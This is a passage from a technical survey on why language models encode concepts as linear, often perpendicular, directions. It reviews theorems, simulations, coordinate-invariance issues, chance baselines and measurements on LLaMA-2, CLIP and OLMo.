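| 1/1,000 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Going from the fourth row to the last takes about 440 times as much training. The starting length matters far more than training time. If the vectors start at length 0.1 instead of 1, the two token differences already have a cosine of 0.996 when the ratio is 1/10. Strong alignment in a model trained for a finite time therefore depends on a small initialization. The theorem doesn't include this condition because it describes only the limit.

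### What the theorems leave out

Jiang and colleagues describe their loss as a subproblem of next-token prediction. It contains only two contexts, although a model with m concepts has 3^m types of context. It treats each difference vector as a free parameter, but "queen" belongs to a royalty pair as well as a gender pair, so moving its vector for one concept affects the other. The loss also ignores the probabilities of words that a context allows, and the vectors still come from lookup tables instead of a transformer.

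The most serious omission is the choice of contexts, which Jiang and colleagues illustrate with three concepts. If a model trains only on contexts that fix the first concept, the token vectors form two clusters, one for each value of that concept. If it trains only on contexts that fix the first two concepts together, the token vectors form four clusters, and the difference vectors for the second concept are parallel when the third concept changes but not when the first does. In their example, training on all the contexts made these difference vectors parallel in both cases.

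### Simulations with random graphs

To test the whole objective, Jiang and colleagues generated random directed graphs over 3 to 7 binary concepts. They sampled the probability of each concept, given its parents in the graph, uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7. They then sampled combinations of concept values, hid random entries, and trained a model to predict the full combination from the remaining entries. The model was a pair of lookup tables whose vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts. They trained it with cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. The table shows average cosines between difference vectors for the same concept.

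| Concepts | Among token differences | Among context differences | Between token and context differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

A cosine of 0.972 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees, and 0.997 to about 4 degrees. With 7 concepts, the cosines rose rapidly as the loss fell. The last column matters most for the theory because it shows the match between token and context directions, which Theorem 5 adds to the log-odds results.

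Jiang and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Optimizer.** Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, gave cosines of 0.910 to 0.996 among token differences. The lowest was for 3 concepts.
- **Missing contexts.** With 10 concepts there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones to hide. Training on at most 50 of them gave 0.974 among token differences and 0.946 among context differences, and training on at most 100 gave 0.957 and 0.915.
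- **Missing combinations.** When some combinations of concepts never occurred and some contexts were missing as well, the token differences still had a cosine of 0.951 with 10 concepts and 0.896 with 12. The context differences fell to 0.777 and 0.551.
- **Fewer dimensions.** Reducing the number of dimensions below the number of concepts made the vectors somewhat less aligned, but the effect was small.

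The missing combinations weakened the results the most, and they are also the most relevant variation for real language, where most combinations have no word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger models may have trained for too short a time, or that the new zero probabilities may pull the vectors in other directions. The runs don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why moderate dependence leaves little trace

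The random graphs make the concepts only weakly dependent. If a concept's probability always lies between 0.3 and 0.7, learning the value of one parent provides at most 0.12 bits of information about it, while 1 bit would determine it completely. A model that ignores the dependence therefore loses little accuracy. If the probabilities were 0.01 and 0.99, the parent could provide 0.92 bits.

Even when a model learns the dependence between two concepts, a long shared component can hide it. In the earlier model of two dependent concepts, 30% of royals and 60% of commoners were female, which is within the range of the simulations. "Queen" minus "king" was (−0.847, 0, 1) and "woman" minus "man" was (0.405, 0, 1), 62 degrees apart. These vectors differ only in the first entry. The third entry, which they share, was small only because the context vectors had a 10 in that position. A smaller number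 there would have made the shared entry larger and the angle narrower.

The equations of Theorem 12 imply that joint training lengthens the two sides at nearly the same rate. Using √10 (3.16) as the third entry on both sides leaves every prediction the same. The difference vectors become (−0.847, 0, 3.16) and (0.405, 0, 3.16), and the angle between them falls to 22 degrees. If training continues until the product of the two third entries is 20 instead of 10, the angle falls to 16 degrees, although the dependence is as strong as before. If 1% of royals and 99% of commoners were female, the first entries would be −4.6 and 4.6, and the angle would be 111 degrees even with third entries of 3.16. The simulations therefore show that linear encoding persists under moderate dependence, a weaker result than "random graphs" suggests.

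This way of hiding dependence also needs a spare dimension, such as the first entry here, in which a neutral context like "I saw a" can have a sizeable value without favouring any concept. The simulated models had no such dimension, because the directions for m concepts filled all m dimensions. Where their difference vectors were nearly parallel despite real dependence, the models probably reproduced that dependence only roughly. The small number of dimensions, as well as gradient descent, may therefore have contributed to the high cosines.

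### The full objective

Other work uses the actual loss instead of a subproblem. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, keeps the context vectors fixed and trains all the token vectors on cross-entropy. The result depends on two conditions:

- Some set of token vectors gives the correct log-odds for every two tokens that can follow the same context.
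- Some set of token vectors gives all the tokens that can follow a context the same score, and every other token a score at least 1 lower.

If both hold, the token vectors that gradient descent learns have two parts. One part converges to finite values that match the log-odds of the possible tokens. The other part, which comes from the hidden classification problem, grows without limit in the direction that separates possible from impossible tokens by the widest margin for its length. After long training, this second part dominates, as Jiang and colleagues assumed.

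Thrampoulidis's theorem guarantees the two conditions only when there are more dimensions than distinct contexts. LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions, and any realistic training text has far more distinct contexts. The conditions may hold with fewer dimensions, but the theorem doesn't establish when.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, train the context vectors too. They add a small penalty on the length of all vectors and study what happens as the penalty goes to zero. They use this limit as a stand-in for very long training by gradient descent, but acknowledge that nobody has proved the two equivalent in this setting. They also assume at least as many dimensions as tokens. In the limit, the growing part depends only on which tokens can follow which contexts, not on how often they do. When they trained a four-layer transformer on simplified children's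 stories with 104 distinct tokens, the cosines between its vectors were similar to those they had calculated from the text alone.

This explains why the random graphs made so little difference. With probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, every combination of concepts is possible, so the same tokens can follow the same contexts in every graph, and only the frequencies change. A graph that made some combinations impossible would also change the growing part, as happened in the runs with missing combinations.

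But the limit isn't always linear. For "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", one can calculate it exactly. Make a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, enter 1 if the word can follow the context and 0 if it can't, and subtract each column's average. For these four words, the table meets a condition under which Zhao and colleagues prove that it gives the limiting scores, up to scale. Splitting it into its eigenvector-like parts then gives the token vectors. The cosine between "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" depends on the contexts:

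| Contexts in training | Cosine between the gender differences |
|---|---|
| Each fixes gender or royalty, but not both | 1 |
| All nine types | 0.27 |
| Each fixes both | 0 |

With all nine context types, the limiting vectors have one entry for royalty, one for gender and one for the two jointly. Up to scale, the gender differences are (0, 1.32, 1) and (0, 1.32, −1), which are 74 degrees apart. The joint entry comes from contexts that fix both concepts. Suppose a context allows only "queen". If each word's vector were just the sum of a royalty part and a gender part, the score for "man" would be twice as far below that for "queen" as the scores for "king" and "woman", because "man" differs from "queen" in both concepts. The joint entry removes this extra distance, which makes the vectors longer but barely reduces the loss.

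Theorem 5 does not cover this because its two contexts fix only one concept. The simulations included contexts of every type and still produced nearly parallel vectors, but they had one dimension per concept, which left no room for joint entries. Jiang and colleagues report no runs with more dimensions than concepts. Such runs would show how much of the alignment comes from gradient descent.

### Alignment that peaks and fades

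A different theory leads to the same number. *How are linear representations learned?* solves the complete course of training for linear networks with two concepts, under a squared-error loss and strong symmetry assumptions. For each of the inputs and the targets, let ν be the strength of the joint component divided by the strength of the concept itself. The final cosine between the concept's difference vectors is then

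( 1 − √(ν_inputs × ν_targets) ) / ( 1 + √(ν_inputs × ν_targets) )

Suppose each of the four words is a separate input and its target lists the contexts that allow it. Then ν is 1 for the inputs and 1/3 for the targets, and the formula gives 0.27. Alignment is perfect only if the inputs or the targets have no joint component, for example when the network has a separate label to predict for each concept. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* also studies separate labels and shows that a classifier trained by gradient descent can transfer stably to unseen combinations only if the representation is a sum of parts. Neither result guarantees alignment in a language model, because a next token is a single label for a whole combination.

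Training stops long before a model reaches the limit, so the path to it matters too. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, find that models learn the strongest parts of the centred table first. They prove this for a squared-error loss and small initial vectors, where the time to learn a part is inversely proportional to its strength. In the four-word example, gender and royalty each have a strength of √3 and the joint part has a strength of 1, so the joint part takes 1.7 times as long to learn. After the model learns gender and royalty, but before it learns the joint part, the gender differences are close to parallel. A two-layer transformer showed a similar order, separating animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learning finer categories later.

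In that example, each part corresponds to a concept because the set of contexts is perfectly symmetric. In tables built from simple children's stories and from Wikipedia text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single parts usually had no clear meaning. Recognizable categories, such as past-tense verbs or numbers, appeared only when they combined the signs of five to seven parts. Gradient descent may therefore favour a few strong directions that are not the directions for human concepts.

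The last row of the table is a problem for language models. A long context rarely occurs twice in the training data, so it usually has a single next token and fixes every concept at once. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this case with transformers that had to name a combination of one of two colours and one of four shapes. The eight labels did not indicate that a red circle and a red square have anything in common. After 30 passes through the data, the context vectors were nevertheless grouped by shared colour and shape. After 10,000 passes, the larger models had moved towards an arrangement in which all eight labels are equally far apart. In that arrangement, "red circle" minus "blue circle" is perpendicular to "red square" minus "blue square", so the shapes no longer share a colour direction.

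The early grouping can't come from shared next tokens, since there were none, and nothing in a lookup table would produce it. It must depend on how the transformer computes similar vectors from similar inputs, which the theorems about free vectors do not cover. The final collapse was also strongest near the output, while the shared structure could remain visible in earlier layers.

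## Why different concepts get perpendicular directions

Researchers often find that the directions for unrelated concepts, such as gender and language, are nearly perpendicular. The training objective alone can't explain this because it doesn't determine the angles. An explanation needs something else that favours particular angles, such as the vocabulary, the training algorithm or a limit on the lengths of vectors. It also has to improve on the simpler explanation that almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

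### What the probabilities leave open

Rescaling the toy model's entries earlier changed an angle but no probabilities. More generally, we can multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse of A's transpose, and the two matrices cancel in every inner product. For example, in two dimensions, if A adds a vector's second entry to its first, the matching change to context vectors subtracts the first entry from the second.

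| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| woman | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| king | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| queen | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| context | (1, −0.5) | (1, −1.5) |

The context's inner products with the four words are still 0, −0.5, 2 and 1.5. But the gender difference changed from (0, 1) to (1, 1), while the royalty difference is still (2, 0), so the angle between them fell from 90 to 45 degrees. Other matrices can produce any angle between 0 and 180 degrees. Parallel differences stay parallel, so this problem didn't arise in the earlier theorems.

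Yao and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is incomplete unless it specifies which coordinate changes count as mere changes of description. Any property the claim mentions must stay the same under all of those changes.

| Allowed changes | What survives |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Parallel differences, the dimension of a subspace |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, plus a shift | The above, and angles |
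| Rotations and reflections, plus a shift | The above, and lengths and distances |

A full statement also names the object (such as a direction or a subspace), the procedure that computes it and the property it is supposed to have. The procedure can add its own assumptions. For example, principal component analysis requires a notion of length because it ranks directions by variance, while subtracting one class's average vector from another's does not.

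Researchers can't avoid the problem by allowing only rotations, because the architecture may permit other changes that leave the model's function the same. LLaMA-2, for example, multiplies each entry of its last vector by a learned factor just before the output layer. Doubling one factor and halving the corresponding entry of every token vector changes the weights and the angles but not the function the model computes. A trained model still has one particular set of weights, so its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they say researchers must show that the angles recur across training runs before attributing them to anything more general.

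### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues' causal inner product makes the token directions of two concepts perpendicular if the concepts are causally separable. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* formally defines this as the output being well defined for every combination of the concepts' values. Gender and royalty are causally separable because "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" all exist, even if most royals in the text are male. Switching from English to French and switching from English to German are not causally separable, because no word can result from both switches.

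Making such concepts perpendicular is a weak requirement by itself, since any set of linearly independent vectors is perpendicular under some inner product. It becomes testable once the inner product comes from something other than the concepts themselves. Park and colleagues use the covariance matrix Σ of all token vectors, counting each token in the vocabulary once:

⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u′

The formula follows from an assumption about the vocabulary: a random token's inner products with the context-side directions of any two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Let u be the token direction for gender and v the context-side direction that changes gender alone. By definition, u has a zero inner product with the context-side direction of every other concept. Under the assumption, so does Σv. If there are as many concepts as dimensions, and their context-side directions are linearly independent,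 only one line has this property. So u is a multiple of Σv, and Σ⁻¹u is a multiple of v. The causal inner product of the token directions for two separable concepts is therefore zero, since steering one concept doesn't change the other.

The leaning toy model from the beginning, with "man" at (0, 0), "woman" at (0, 1), "king" at (2, 1) and "queen" at (2, 2), shows the effect. The gender difference (0, 1) and the royalty difference (2, 1) are 63 degrees apart. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

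Σ = [ 1, 0.5 ; 0.5, 0.5 ] and Σ⁻¹ = [ 2, −2 ; −2, 4 ]

Multiplying the royalty difference by Σ⁻¹ gives (2, 0), whose inner product with the gender difference is zero. Multiplying the gender difference by Σ⁻¹ gives (−2, 4), which is twice the vector (−1, 2) that changed only gender in this model.

This inner product also solves the coordinate problem, because if A multiplies every token vector, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the As cancel in the formula. An equivalent method is to whiten the token vectors by multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2) and then use the ordinary inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does this to compare languages, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also applies the matching change to context vectors.

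The argument's weak point is its assumption that concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Suppose the toy vocabulary has a second word for a king with the same vector as "king". Gender and royalty are still causally separable, but royal words are now more often male, and the angle between the two directions under the new Σ is 80 degrees instead of 90. The covariance is a reasonable choice of inner product, but causal separability alone doesn't determine that choice.

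### From accurate probabilities to perpendicular tokens

Jiang and colleagues derive perpendicularity from their latent concept model (Theorem 7). If no chain of lines connects two concepts in the graph, and the model has learned the right probabilities, then the token difference for one concept is perpendicular to the change in the context vector that settles the other. For example, "queen" minus "king" is perpendicular to the vector for "The ruler of a kingdom is a" minus the vector for "I saw a".

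Both contexts leave gender open and allow both "king" and "queen". In the latent concept model, each context only rescales the probabilities of the words it allows, so the odds of "queen" to "king" are the same in both. By the log-odds identity, the two context vectors then have the same inner product with the vector "queen" minus "king", so their difference is perpendicular to that vector.

This argument does not use the graph. In the earlier three-dimensional model of dependent concepts, where 30% of royals and 60% of commoners were female, "queen" minus "king" was (−0.847, 0, 1) and the context step was (0, 10, 0). These two vectors are perpendicular even though the concepts are dependent. This may help explain why Jiang and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions in their simulations even for concepts connected in the graph.

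The theorem compares a token vector with a context vector, and their inner product stays the same under any change of coordinates. It therefore doesn't yet give an angle between two token directions. For example, the theorem holds in the earlier three-dimensional model of independent concepts, but the token differences for gender and royalty, (−0.405, 0, 1) and (−1.386, 1, 0), are 72 degrees apart.

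Corollary 8 closes this gap by assuming that each concept has a matched representation, with the same direction for tokens and contexts. All gender differences are then multiples of one vector u. By the theorem, u is perpendicular to the steps from "royalty open" to "royal" and from "royalty open" to "common". It is therefore also perpendicular to the difference between these steps, which runs from "common" to "royal". Under the assumption, that difference is parallel to the royalty difference between tokens, so the token directions for gender and royalty are perpendicular.

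The assumption limits how concepts can depend on each other, since parallel token differences already rule out cases such as women being a minority of royals but a majority of commoners. It also limits the choice of coordinates, because a change that stretches token vectors along one axis shrinks context vectors along it, so their directions no longer match. The explanation therefore relies on gradient descent to produce matched directions, as it does in the simplified training problem that Jiang and colleagues solved. Gradient descent can do this because its steps depend on the coordinates, even though the probabilities do not.

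Jiang and colleagues also give an informal reason why the match need not be perfect. Near-zero probabilities make the inner product between a concept's token and context differences large, while inner products between different concepts usually have to be small to fit the data. Suppose all the vectors are equally long and each concept's token and context differences match. If the inner product is 20 for the same concept and 1 for different ones, the cosine between different concepts is 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that in real language models, tokens may not determine their concepts and the match may be imperfect.

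### Generalizing to unseen combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh start from what a network can do instead of from how the data arose. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they ask what an image encoder's vectors must look like if simple classifiers are to recognize familiar concepts in new combinations. The encoder stays fixed, and for each concept, gradient descent trains a linear classifier on images that show only some of the possible combinations. They set three requirements:

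- **Divisibility.** For every combination of concept values, some region of the space must exist that the classifiers assign to it.
- **Transferability.** Classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations must be right about all combinations.
- **Stability.** Classifiers trained on different permitted sets must give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but Uselis and colleagues list divisibility separately because it sets a minimum number of dimensions.

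Their theorem is about k concepts with two values each, and two rules for which training sets are permitted. The first rule permits every set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The second permits only sets of k + 1 combinations, made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 combinations, so each training set contains 513 of them under the first rule and 11 under the second. Under either rule, if the three requirements are met, each image vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and the difference vectors of different concepts must be perpendicular.

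With two concepts, shape and colour, both rules allow any three of the four combinations. The proof relies on gradient descent converging to the maximum-margin boundary, which lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes.

1. Train on the blue circle, the blue square and the red circle. The blue square is the only square, so it must be one of the points closest to the boundary. Scale the classifier so that the closest points score 1 or −1. Each combination is the only one of its shape in some training set, and stability makes all these classifiers the same, so every square scores exactly 1 and every circle exactly −1. The same holds for colour.
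2. The classifier's weight vector w points along the shortest line between the classes. In the first training set, this line runs from some point p, on the segment between the two circles, to the blue square. If the red square replaces the red circle, the line runs from the blue circle to some point q on the segment between the two squares. Both lines have the same length and direction, so the midpoint of p and q is also the midpoint of the blue circle and the blue square.
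3. The colour classifier gives that midpoint a score of −1, because both blue shapes score −1. If p or q contained any share of a red shape, the score would be higher. So p is the blue circle, q is the blue square, and their difference is a fixed multiple of w.
4. The red circle and red square differ by the same multiple of w, so the four vectors form a parallelogram. Changing the colour doesn't change the shape score, so the colour difference is perpendicular to w. The parallelogram is a rectangle.

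With more concepts, the vectors form the corners of a box. Uselis and colleagues write out the proof for the small training sets. It also works for the large ones if the model is trained on all combinations with one value of a concept and a single combination with the other value. They also prove the converse, that vectors arranged as the corners of a box satisfy all three requirements.

The theorem makes no assumption about how often concepts occur together, because the maximum-margin boundary depends only on which combinations are in the training set. With ten concepts, the small training sets have eleven combinations, and ten of them share the same value for any given concept. The directions are perpendicular because the margins that gradient descent maximizes are measured in ordinary distance. Changing the encoder's coordinates would slant the box, and the same classifiers would no longer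 be stable.

### How much rests on stability

A slanted arrangement shows what happens without stability. Put the blue circle at (0, 0), the blue square at (3, 0), the red circle at (1, 3) and the red square at (4, 3). The shape difference (3, 0) and the colour difference (1, 3) are 72 degrees apart, but classifiers trained on any three combinations are right about the fourth. Two of the training sets give these shape classifiers:

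| Training set | Predicts "square" if | Probability of "square" for the blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle, blue square, red circle | 3x − y > 4.5 | 73% |
| Red circle, red square, blue circle | x > 2.5 | 58% |

The probabilities use the scaling from the proof. Both classifiers label all four images correctly, but with different levels of confidence. When the shape and colour differences have equal lengths, the classifiers transfer at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees. Transferability therefore only restricts the angle to that range, while stability requires exactly 90 degrees. Transferability also doesn't require the vectors to be exact sums, because every classifier still transfers if one corner of a rectangle moves slightly.

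As training continues, gradient descent keeps pushing the classifiers' probabilities towards 0 or 1. In the example, both probabilities approach 100%, so the disagreement over the four images disappears. The classifiers still disagree about vectors that lie between those of the four images. For an image at (2, 0), one predicts "square" and the other "circle". The proof needs the classifiers to agree at every point in the space, although the formal requirement mentions only the vectors of actual inputs. If those inputs are just the four combinations, the theorem fails in the limit of long training. If they fill the space, agreement means that every training set gives the same boundary, which is enough for the proof.

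Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and leave approximate versions to future work. They also point out that developers train an encoder once on one dataset, whereas the theorem considers retraining on every permitted dataset. The word "requires" in their title therefore applies to a stricter kind of generalization than getting new combinations right.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

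To see how close real encoders' representations come to forming a box, Uselis and colleagues examined 28 pretrained models from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from images with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. They used three collections in which every image has known concept values: rendered animals against various backgrounds (four concepts), simple coloured shapes (six), and photographs of objects on a robot arm (seven).

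They rebuilt each image's vector as a sum of averages, one for each concept value, as Trager and colleagues had done for captions. They first removed the parts of the vectors that the concept classifiers ignored and whitened the rest, so that a few dominant directions couldn't inflate the score. The sums explained about 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The remaining variance was spread over many directions.

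For angles, they took the direction from a concept's overall average to each of its values and computed absolute cosines.

| | Pretrained encoders | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Between values of different concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Between values of the same concept | 0.53 to 0.55 | higher than between concepts |

Training therefore seems to make the concepts more nearly perpendicular. But the untrained encoder also has higher cosines within concepts than between them, so this contrast alone isn't evidence of learning. On a fourth collection, whose captions combine words such as an adjective and a noun, the cosines for one CLIP model differed only slightly, at 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective. The untrained baseline averaged 0.49 both within and between the two groups.

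In separate simulations, Uselis and colleagues trained a freely adjustable vector for each combination of concepts, together with the classifiers. In most runs, sums of per-concept parts explained at least 70% of the variance in these vectors, and the cosines between concept directions fell as the number of concepts rose. Ordinary classification losses can therefore produce approximately this geometry even without a test on unseen combinations.

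### Perpendicular by chance

These cosines mean little without a comparison to chance. The inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has an average of zero and a variance of 1/d. With LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a typical pair is within one degree of perpendicular. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) calls perpendicularity the "default condition" in such high-dimensional spaces. Golechha and Nandi raised this objection to Park and colleagues in 2024. According to Lee and colleagues, it weakened the claim that causal separability makes concept vectors perpendicular, since random concepts can pass the same test.

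Whitening makes the problem worse. Raw token vectors often vary much more along some directions than others, which gives random pairs larger cosines. Whitening removes this effect whether or not the vectors mean anything. In the extreme case of three words in two dimensions, whitening produces an equilateral triangle whichever words they are.

Whitening can also hide a real overlap. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examines the planes in which models represent two timers running at once. Whitening increased the angle between the planes to the range for unrelated subspaces. Yet the planes shared a direction that alone provided about 47% of the above-chance accuracy in decoding one of the timers. Without whitening, removing that direction raised the angle between the remaining directions from 54.8 to 78.3 degrees.

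Different baselines answer different parts of the objection:

- **Shuffled labels** test whether a concept has a direction at all. Difference vectors for the same concept should be far more parallel than those for random pairs of words. Jiang and colleagues found such alignment in LLaMA-2, which chance in 4,096 dimensions can't explain. But this doesn't show that the angles between concepts are meaningful.
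- **Few dimensions** make perpendicularity unlikely by chance. Two random directions in three dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.5, and in seven dimensions it is 0.31. Jiang and colleagues' main simulations had only three to seven dimensions, so nearly perpendicular directions there do need an explanation.
- **An untrained network** separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. Uselis and colleagues computed their cosines without whitening, so whitening can't account for the fall from 0.32 to about 0.1.
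- **Random directions** show whether perpendicularity goes beyond chance. The encoders in that study have between 384 and 1,280 dimensions, where random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.02 to 0.04. The trained encoders' concepts are less perpendicular than that.

An untrained encoder maps all images to a few similar directions, and training spreads them out, but not as far as random directions would be. The data therefore support the claim that training reduces overlap between concepts, but not that it makes concepts more perpendicular than random directions. For large language models, near-zero cosines between unrelated concepts are weak evidence for any of the three theories. A better test would use related concepts, for which a theory predicts a particular angle other than 90 degrees.

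### How many directions fit

A space with d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but allowing small deviations increases the number enormously. The probability that two random unit vectors have an absolute cosine above ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). Adding up this probability over all pairs shows that at least exp(dε²/4) directions can fit with every cosine at or below ε. For 4,096 dimensions, this gives:

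| Largest cosine allowed | Largest deviation from 90 degrees | Directions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | exactly 4,096 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 degrees | at least 28,000 |
| 0.15 | 8.6 degrees | at least 10 billion |
| 0.2 | 11.5 degrees | at least 6 × 10¹⁷ |

Small overlaps add up when many concepts are present at once. If m other concepts are present with equal strength and random directions, the error in reading one concept is typically √m/64 of its strength. This ratio is about 0.1 for 41 other concepts and 0.5 for 1,000. A network can therefore represent far more concepts than it has dimensions only if each input involves few concepts.

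Uselis and colleagues prove that, without that restriction, the space needs at least k dimensions for linear classifiers to recognize k concepts correctly in every combination, however many values each concept has. If each concept has two values, each needs a flat boundary, and the k boundaries must divide the space into 2^k regions. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations of three concepts. k dimensions are always enough, even with many values per concept, because each concept can have its own axis with its values in order along it.

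A classifier that gives one fixed score to the right value and another to every wrong value needs at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k concepts with n values each. For ten concepts with 100 values each, that is 991 dimensions instead of the minimum of 10. The number of dimensions also depends on the training loss. In the simulations, training with cross-entropy over each concept's values came close to the minimum of k dimensions, while training with a separate yes-or-no loss for each value often required about 2k.

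A network's concepts can be read out linearly even when their directions are far from perpendicular, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose a network represents one concept by the vector (1, 0) and another by (1, 0.1), which are about 6 degrees apart. The readout vectors (1, −10) and (0, 10) recover each concept perfectly, because each has an inner product of 1 with its own concept vector and 0 with the other. But these readout vectors are about ten times as long as the concept vectors, so they magnify noise about tenfold. Garg and colleagues show that if the readout and concept vectors all have lengths near 1, each readout vector must point in nearly the same direction as its concept vector, and different concept vectors must be nearly perpendicular.

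## What trained models show, and where linear encoding fails

The gradient descent theory predicts that a concept has the same direction in a language model's token vectors as in its context vectors. This is a good test of the theory because a model can predict text accurately without the two directions matching, and random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never match. Jiang and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and found only a partial match. Researchers later examined which concepts have a linear encoding at all, and several studies found concepts that no single direction can represent.

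### Token and context directions in LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues reused Park and colleagues' 27 concepts for tokens. Contexts are harder, because people struggle to write two natural texts that differ in exactly one concept. They therefore sampled translated sentences from a collection of books for four language pairs: French–Spanish, French–German, English–French and German–Spanish. They averaged the context differences for each language pair and measured the cosine similarity between that average and the average token difference for each of the 27 concepts. The similarity was relatively high for the matching concept, nearly as high for other language concepts, and low for unrelated concepts.

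Part of this result follows from the model predicting well. A good model gives Spanish words higher odds relative to French ones after Spanish text than after French text. By the log-odds identity, the step from French to Spanish contexts must therefore tend to have a positive inner product with the step from French to Spanish tokens. Under the theory, the two steps should also be nearly parallel, but they were less closely aligned in LLaMA-2 than in the simulations.

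A second test used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In one pair, a man can't lift his son because he is "so weak" or "so heavy", and the word determines who "he" is. Jiang and colleagues compared the difference between the two contexts with the difference between the two words' token vectors. The cosine averaged 0.042 (an angle of almost 88 degrees) for matching contexts and words and 0.011 for mismatched ones, while the simulations had reached about 0.98. The highest mismatched cosine was 0.081, so some matching pairs scored below it.

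This test requires more than the theory predicts. A sentence that ends in "weak" doesn't make "weak" a likelier next word than "heavy", so predicting the next word hardly requires the context vector to encode the difference in the form the output layer uses. A cosine between a token vector and a context vector also depends on the choice of coordinates. Jiang and colleagues say the partial alignment strongly validates their theory. It shows that token and context vectors are related, but the explanation of perpendicular directions assumed a full match, which LLaMA-2 doesn't have. The later tests on LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1 compared difference vectors with classifiers, so they don't settle this question.

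Lee and colleagues note that even on the token side, Park and colleagues found no direction for the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

### How often two terms must occur together

Why do some relations have a linear encoding and others not? Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training data. They studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it turns a vector s for the subject, in a middle layer, into a vector o for the object, in the last layer. Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single formula could replace them for every musician:

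o ≈ W s + b

They calculated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples per relation. W is an average of Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output entry changes when an input entry changes slightly. They then measured how often an edit based on the formula made the model give another subject's answer, for example "guitar" for Miles Davis. They called this share "causality" and treated a relation as nearly perfectly linear if its causality was above 90%.

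This is a looser sense of "linear" than requiring a shared difference vector. If every instrument's vector were its musician's vector plus one fixed vector, W would leave s unchanged. But W can be any matrix, so it can also rotate and stretch s.

The researchers counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in about 2 trillion tokens of training text for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They also used counts for an older model, GPT-J. Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Relations were consistently linear above about 1,000 co-occurrences in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The stage of training made no difference, and relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens were very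 likely to be linear by then.

The thresholds are better evidence that frequent co-occurrence is enough for linear encoding than that it is necessary, because some rarer relations were also linear. A model can also recall facts without a linear map. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time with five examples in its prompt. Causality for this relation was only 44%.

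The link to the theory is indirect. Log-odds matching concerns ratios of frequencies, which stay the same if every count doubles. Counts could still matter because a model learns the ratios more precisely from more examples, but Merullo and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't change the training data, so common relations may be linear for some reason other than frequency, such as another difference between the country-capital and person-mother relations.

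The correlation is strong enough that measures of linearity can be used to estimate how often a term occurred in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to do this on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's probabilities. Individual estimates can still be far off, such as 974,550 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, which occurred 2,817 times.

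### Layers before the last

The relation maps start in a middle layer, where the theorems about log-odds no longer apply. Let h be the vector at an earlier layer, and let F stand for the rest of the network, so that the context vector is F(h). Adding a small vector v to h changes the log-odds of two tokens by approximately

v · ( J(h)ᵀ Δ )

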